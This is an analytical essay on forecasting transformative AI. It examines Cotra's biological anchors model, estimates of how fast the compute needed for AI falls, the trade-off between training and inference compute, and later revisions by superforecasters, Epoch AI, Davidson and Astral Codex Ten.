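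The review draws a reply from Cotra's report, which is that enough compute can in principle always replace knowledge. A programmer who knows nothing about Go strategy could search every possible game, and a developer with no idea how to build a mind could re-run evolution. On this view R(2020) is finite after all, but that doesn't make the formula useful for forecasting. Searching every game of Go would take vastly more compute than exists, so nearly all the fall from that figure to AlphaGo's would come from a few inventions. Averaging this fall over the years can't show when the next invention will come. Cotra separately adjusts her probabilities to allow for breakthroughs, but that adjustment doesn't provide a value for h.

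### Karnofsky's reply

In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says that most of the criticism targets an assumption Cotra never made. He quotes her report's argument that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well have developed it "through that route or any cheaper route". The route whose cost she could estimate is training a huge model by trial and error. Karnofsky thinks developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI that way, but he uses the calculation to estimate the latest it is likely to arrive.

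Developers can use whichever working method needs the least compute, so the true requirement can't be higher than the requirement for Cotra's route. Suppose her route needs 10^34 FLOP in 2020 and its requirement halves every two years, reaching 1.6 × 10^32 by 2032. If somebody then invents a different approach that needs only 10^29, the requirement drops about 1,600-fold at once. The two-year halving time still gives a correct upper bound, but as an estimate of the requirement it is now too high by a factor of 1,600. Over the 12 years, the requirement halved every 8.7 months on average, but no measurement made before 2032 would have shown that.

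So the reply supports treating the forecast as a bound, but it supports the halving time only as a property of one route. A long halving time is the cautious choice for a bound, so Cotra's decision to lengthen the ImageNet figure is easier to defend in a bound than in a best guess. However, she presented her results as a rough central estimate. She thought routes needing less compute made her probabilities too low, but that other distortions, such as near-term shortages of data, pushed them up. She expected that developers would probably have found an entirely different path by about 2075.

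The bound also depends on Cotra's route working. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of the brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT design probably wouldn't be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. This is their main disagreement, and a halving time can't settle it, because a method can need steadily less compute for everything it can do and still never manage the task in question.

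An estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI isn't an upper bound if the method it assumes never works. For example, in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected the largest computers to match his estimate of the brain's computation, 10^13 operations per second. They did so in 2008, but nobody knew how to turn that much computation into human-level AI.

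Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts networks as an example of a change that might upset the calculation, though he didn't expect them to succeed. Developers did adopt them, but the gain is usually estimated at about twofold, which a multiplier can describe. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten post concluded that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had happened yet. The nearest candidate was the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which the post calls a "kink" in the trend.

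### Reasoning, tools and longer inference

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The models then produce long chains of intermediate steps, so each answer takes more inference compute (computation during use).

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes groups reasoning with tools, the ability to handle images, and training on human feedback as changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. He considers them important but thinks they have little to do with claims that training efficiency improves exponentially. A commenter disagreed and argued that a small model with these improvements can match a larger one without them, so the difference in compute measures the gain. The commenter also said that reinforcement learning had made advanced mathematics and programming possible when they had been far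 out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that is literally true, no larger version of the old models would match the new ones on those tasks, so the comparison can't measure the gain where the improvement is greatest.

The answer also depends on how performance is measured. Reasoning training isn't meant to improve text prediction, so its value would barely show up in the eight-month halving time, though it can look very large on a mathematics benchmark.

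Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much extra pretraining compute would match the gains from reasoning training on several benchmarks. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to scores for one developer's models. They used this curve to estimate the compute an ordinary model would need to reach a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the model it was probably built from. On a set of difficult science questions, matching OpenAI's o1 would take about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, and the central estimate overall was about 10 times. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 per cent to the original compute.

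Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it ignored other improvements in training. The gain also varied by task: for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. We therefore can't apply a tenfold gain on mathematics to transformative AI without knowing how much of the work it must do resembles mathematics.

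Very large equivalents may also correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out at any budget. An ordinary model would need much more text to use the extra compute, and Epoch AI notes that there may not be enough. Developers could generate synthetic text, but the curve might then change.

Tool use is the clearest case where a compute equivalent stops making sense. A model that can search the web can answer a question about yesterday's election, while a model without search could only guess, however much extra training it got on last year's text. The two might still get similar average scores on a broad test where few questions need recent information, and a researcher could calculate a compute ratio from those scores. Although that ratio would summarize the test fairly, it would be a bad guide to any job that depends on current information.

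### Training compute that inference can replace

The tenfold gain from reasoning seems to be the product of two roughly equal gains, about 3.2-fold from training and 3.2-fold from longer inference. Epoch AI separated the two by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. Extended thinking made the model's answers 10 to 20 times longer, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is computation moved to inference, where it recurs every time a user asks a question.

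*GATE* includes a formula for this exchange. If a model uses ι times the normal amount of compute on a task, it performs as well as a model trained with ι^(1/m) times as much compute. Epoch AI puts m between 1 and 2. When m is 2, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP that uses 100 times the normal compute on a task performs like one trained with 10^31 FLOP. When m is 1, as in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. The figures for Claude imply an m of 2 to 2.6, so inference compute was a slightly worse substitute for training compute there than *GATE* assumes.

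Two hypothetical systems do the same work equally well, with m equal to 2. System A uses ten times as much training compute as System B, and its network is about 3.2 times larger, so each step of its reasoning takes about 3.2 times as much compute. System B makes up the difference by reasoning for 100 times as many steps, so it uses about 32 times as much compute per task.

| | System A | System B |
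|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^31 | 10^30 |
| Inference compute per task (FLOP) | 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^20 |
| Total after 1 billion tasks | 1.0 × 10^31 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Total after 29 billion tasks | 1.0 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^31 |
| Total after 1 trillion tasks | 2.0 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^32 |

The question "how much training compute does this work require?" has two correct answers, 10^31 for System A and 10^30 for System B. System B uses less total compute for a laboratory that wants to solve a limited number of hard problems. System A uses less for an economy that runs a billion copies, each doing ten tasks a day, because its savings on each task make up for its extra training compute in about three days. The second case is closer to the one Cotra pictured.

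*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of a developer's total compute. If most of that compute goes to pretraining, ten times as much inference hardly changes the total. If most goes to deployment, ten times as much inference raises the total nearly tenfold, while ten times as much pretraining raises it only about threefold, because the larger network takes more compute to run.

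This can also create a false halving time. If developers switched from System A to System B over four years, the training requirement would fall tenfold, or once every 14 months, without any improvement in training methods. The dispute over MIRI's catch-up estimates raised the same problem. To separate the two effects, a forecaster has to state the amount of inference:

R(t, ι) = R(2020) × 2^(−(t−2020)/h) × ι^(−1/m)

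Here h describes progress at a fixed amount of inference. Cotra's estimate also implicitly fixes this amount, since she assumed a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Letting inference replace a factor of ten in training compute would lower her requirement by the same amount as eight years of progress at a 30-month halving time.

That reduction could happen only once. According to *GATE*, a single technique can usually move at most one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference, and all techniques combined rarely move more than a few. Beyond that, a task may be too hard for the smaller model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, in which one program produces several answers and another picks the best. Extra inference was more useful than extra training when the task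 was easy enough and the second program could judge answers well, but the advantage shrank as the task became harder. Much of the research that might transform an economy is hard, and its results are difficult to check.

The best way to train a model also depends on how people will use it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers a model with N parameters that makes k attempts at each question. Running it takes about 2Nk FLOP per token, so an inference budget of 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token allows one attempt by a model with a trillion parameters or 100 attempts by a model with 10 billion. When the paper accounts for this tradeoff, the best plan is to train a much smaller model on far more text than the usual rules recommend. A compute requirement calculated under those rules, which ignore inference compute, may therefore describe a model that no developer would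 choose to build.

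## How well has the 2020 conversion held up, and how have later forecasts changed it?

Cotra converted a 16-month halving time for the compute needed for image classification into a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years for transformative AI. Later forecasters have made the same kind of conversion with different inputs. A rough comparison with newer estimates of algorithmic progress suggests that she expected much too little progress. Her decision to lengthen the halving time explains only part of the shortfall.

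### Superforecasters on ImageNet

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. One question asked by what factor training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted the answers into a halving time that Cotra's model could use:

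h = 6 / log₂(F(2030) / F(2024))

F is the improvement over AlexNet, and six is the number of years between the two dates. The superforecasters' median answers give a halving time of 1.6 years, so they must have expected efficiency to rise about 13-fold over those six years. The halving time depends only on the ratio of the two answers, so multiplying both by ten would not change it.

The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years, or 19 months, is a little slower than Hernandez and Brown's measurement but faster than the rate Cotra assumed for any of her anchors. But the superforecasters were forecasting progress on one narrow task, and Cotra expected compute requirements to fall faster for such tasks than for a transformative model. Hadshar guessed that Cotra's range began at 14 months before she adjusted for this difference. Her final range begins at 24 months, so the adjustment would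 have lengthened the halving time about 1.7-fold. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' figure gives 2.72 years, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.55 to 5.78. That is near the middle of Cotra's range, so if one accepts the adjustment, she and the superforecasters disagree little about algorithmic progress.

With the superforecasters' median answers, Cotra's model gives a 20 per cent chance that a developer can afford the necessary compute by 2050, compared with 46 per cent with her own inputs. Most of the difference comes from the slower trends they expected in chip prices and spending, and the 1.7-fold adjustment hardly changes the result. The superforecasters also didn't share the model's assumptions. Their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was under 4 per cent, while the model gives about 35 per cent with their inputs.

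Forecasters who extrapolated past growth on ImageNet gave answers above the median, and the rest expected a slowdown. Some argued that researchers had turned from efficiency to very large models, or that a strong image classifier might need a minimum amount of computation. Others pointed to a public leaderboard where recent networks reached good accuracy with far fewer operations than EfficientNet. That is weak evidence about training compute, because the operations needed for one photograph don't show how many photographs a network has to process during training. Forecasters also noted that the record of efficiency gains is rarely updated. OpenAI's table has no ImageNet entry after May 2019, which makes the 2024 answers hard to check.

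### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She did so mainly because she had lowered the bar for what a model would need to do, and measured halving times had little to do with the change. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By August 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, since the resulting systems would soon help to automate the rest. She expected this to take a smaller model, trained with shorter delays before feedback.

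In the formula for the compute requirement, that change lowers R(2020) but does not affect h. The same is true of the weight she added to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. She also corrected her figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price, and developers used about 1.5 times as much of their chips' capacity. Together, these corrections raise the computation per dollar by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. Algorithmic progress with a 30-month halving time would take about eight years to reduce the compute requirement by the same factor.

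She described her 2020 projections of algorithmic progress, prices and spending as trendlines that she "didn't put very much thought into". She wanted to replace them with a model in which progress depends on investment in research, including research done by AI systems, and expected it to show faster progress. But she based none of her main updates on a new measurement of algorithmic efficiency, and Hadshar's later comparison still lists her halving times as 2 to 3.5 years.

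One of her updates instead raised her estimate of the compute requirement, even though it reflected a discovery that made training more efficient. Under the scaling rule she used in 2020, the data a model needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Under the Chinchilla rule, it grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so a model of the size she had derived from the brain needs more data. Commenters on the post found the increase perverse, since developers could have kept using the old rule. They were right if the target is a level of performance, as it is in the formula. The increase makes sense only if we treat the size of the brain as fixed and assume that evolution balanced size and experience in the most efficient way.

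In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built the kind of model Cotra wanted. It includes the effect of AI systems on AI research, and this addition moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson counts every form of algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute and assumes that developers will reach their goal by improving and scaling current methods, without a new paradigm.

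### Epoch AI's domain transfer multiplier

Cotra never stated how much of the progress on ImageNet she expected to carry over. Epoch AI made this a separate number in its 2023 Direct Approach model, which uses a scaling law for language models to estimate the compute requirement. This requirement is the training compute a language model would need before a human judge, reading text as long as a scientific paper, could no longer reliably tell its work from an expert's. The Direct Approach then projects spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress to find the year in which developers can meet the requirement.

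For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI started from Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80 per cent interval 0.244 to 0.775). It multiplied this rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", the same quantity as τ. A value of 1 means potentially transformative models improve as fast as image classifiers.

Epoch AI gave the multiplier a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.410 and a standard deviation of 0.488. The median is e^(−0.410), or about 0.66, and the 80 per cent range is 0.36 to 1.24. The distribution implies about a one-in-five chance that transformative models improve faster than image classifiers.

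Epoch AI justifies these numbers only with a poll of its own staff. It says that progress might well be faster or slower than in vision, but cites no experiment on transfer. The multiplier is an improvement on an adjustment hidden inside the halving time because readers can see what the forecasters assumed and change it, though it doesn't reduce the judgement involved.

Even the rate for vision is less certain than it looks. The technical appendix uses 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.156, while the main text uses 0.4. The appendix probably kept an old setting, because its figures give an 80 per cent range of 0.35 to 0.75, which matches the staff poll that Epoch AI used for algorithmic progress before it switched to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. The difference matters about as much as a moderate change in the multiplier.

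| Domain transfer multiplier | Halving time, vision rate of 0.4 | Halving time, vision rate of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 25 months | 18 months |
| 0.66 | 14 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 7 months |
| 1.24 | 7 months | 5 months |

Cotra's halving times imply a τ between 0.38 and 0.67, so Epoch AI's median is near the top of her range. Its central halving time is about half of hers, mainly because it started from a halving time of nine months for vision and she started from 16. Epoch AI also allowed much more total improvement, with a median limit of about 160,000-fold after 2023, again from a staff poll, compared with 1,000-fold for Cotra's medium-delay anchor. With these and other inputs, the model's median year for transformative AI was 2029. Epoch AI presented this as an illustration of what the trends imply and said it wasn't the researchers' overall view.

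### The rate Cotra assumed and later estimates

Scott Alexander concluded in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective that Cotra's forecast came out too late mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's estimates. Cotra and Davidson had both assumed that methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 3 times. Over six years, the first rate lowers a compute requirement about 5-fold and the second about 730-fold.

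Alexander says both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation. He estimates that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for 77 per cent of that gap, measured in doublings. Crox's totals, about 12-fold a year compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model, reduce that share to 53 per cent.

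Alexander adds that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also lowered the model's compute requirement. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, so he cut the effective compute needed for full automation 5,000-fold, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Correcting all the growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement alone moved it further, to 2032. The two changes together moved it to late 2028, or about 2030 when he averaged over several scenarios.

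Alexander finds the 2030 date reassuring because it matches what many people in the field now expect. But both forecasts could be wrong, and so far only the inputs can be checked.

### How much of the error came from the adjustment

Cotra's rate could have been too low because she lengthened the ImageNet halving time or because progress was slower on ImageNet than on language models. The two effects multiply, so taking logarithms separates them. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time gives 0.75 halvings a year, so compute requirements fall about 1.68-fold (2^0.75) each year.

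Total shortfall: log₂(3.0 / 1.3) = 1.206 halvings a year

From lengthening the halving time: log₂(1.68 / 1.3) = 0.371, or 31 per cent

From the lower rate on ImageNet: log₂(3.0 / 1.68) = 0.835, or 69 per cent

If Cotra had made no adjustment, more than two-thirds of the shortfall would have remained. That share depends on which rate is taken as correct. The adjustment would account for 60 per cent of the shortfall if the true rate were 2-fold a year, but only 13 per cent if it were 10-fold, as Ho now guesses for recent models.

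Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but this is doubtful. The table uses the earlier example, in which the compute requirement starts at a billion times what a developer can afford and affordable compute doubles 0.9 times a year. The last column adds Cotra's 1,000-fold limit on total algorithmic progress for the medium-delay anchor and assumes that progress stops abruptly at that limit.

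| Fall in requirement per year | Halvings per year | Years to close the gap, no limit | Years to close the gap, 1,000-fold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 0.38 | 23 | 23 |
| 1.68-fold (ImageNet) | 0.75 | 18 | 22 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.58 | 12 | 22 |

The faster rate brings the date forward by 11 years without the limit, nearly half of which comes from removing the adjustment, but by about one year with the limit. At 3-fold a year, developers would have reached the 1,000-fold limit in 2026, and any further gains would have to come from cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Cotra would have needed to raise her limits as well as her rate, and she had even less evidence for the limits than for the rate.

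### Was ImageNet too easy?

Alexander says the ImageNet rate is low because matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found the simple improvements, whereas work at the frontier of AI is hard and leaves more to find. He says measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress at higher accuracies, but even near AlexNet's level their halving time was about 7.7 months, or 2.9-fold a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's rate for language models. The other method gives 1.68-fold a year for the same easy target, so the target's easiness can't be the main reason for that lower figure.

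In Hernandez and Brown's records, the compute needed to match AlexNet's score fell most slowly in the middle of the period. The four-fold fall in the 25 months from MobileNet to EfficientNet was about as fast as the first improvements on AlexNet. If researchers had run out of simple improvements, this progress should also have slowed towards the end.

MIRI's published catch-up estimates also vary greatly between capability levels, but they are a poor test of how difficulty affects the rate. At any level, the estimated rate can be distorted if the first model to reach that level used more compute than it needed.

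The size of the training run explains more than difficulty does. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the same inventions saved far more compute at the scale of large 2023 models than in very small runs, so a benchmark that takes about 10^17 FLOP would miss most of the gain. However, most of the extra saving comes from the change to Transformers in 2017, which can make a trend through 2023 look fast without speeding up progress after 2020.

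The two rates also differ in whether they include gains from better data. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same 1.28 million photographs, so their rate excludes those gains. The rate for language models includes them, and Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests that data quality may account for most of the measured progress. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, newer training recipes alone reduced the compute requirement by about 1.24-fold a year, slightly less than Cotra assumed. Recipes and text together reduced it by 1.57-fold a year, slightly less than the unadjusted ImageNet rate. These results suggest that part of the gap between 1.68 and 3.0 comes from including better data in only one of the rates, though the models were too small to show that Cotra's assumption was right.

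### Judging one proxy by another

Epoch AI's 3-fold rate comes from existing language models. Anyone who uses it to show that Cotra was wrong about transformative AI assumes that whenever the compute requirement for language models halves, the requirement for a transformative model halves too. Cotra made her adjustment because she doubted that kind of assumption. The table applies different values of τ to the 3-fold rate.

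| Halvings for a transformative model per halving for language models | Fall in requirement per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0-fold | 8 months |
| 0.66, Epoch AI's median for transfer from vision | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| 0.53, Cotra's adjustment from 16 to 30 months | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 0.24 | 1.3-fold | 32 months |

Cotra's assumed rate would be right if only about a quarter of the halvings carried over to transformative AI. That fraction seems too low for a forecaster who expects transformative AI to develop from language models, which already do many kinds of work. A forecaster could defend it more easily if they think that most of the progress came from collecting data for particular tasks and that the remaining tasks will need data nobody has collected.

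The 3-fold rate could also be wrong for language models themselves. Ho warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by a factor of nearly 10. Several published figures are close to 3-fold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different kinds of progress and agree only by coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a halving time of about 22 months for Transformers measured from 2017, excluding gains from better data. If that were the relevant rate, Cotra would have been right to lengthen the 16-month halving time from ImageNet, but would have lengthened it too far.

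Even training a transformative model wouldn't by itself show how fast the compute requirement had fallen. If a developer trained one in 2030 with 10^29 FLOP, that would fit a 2020 requirement of about 6 × 10^33 FLOP that fell 3-fold a year, but also one of about 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP that fell 1.3-fold a year. To tell the two apart, someone would have to work out how much compute 2020 methods would have needed to produce the same model.
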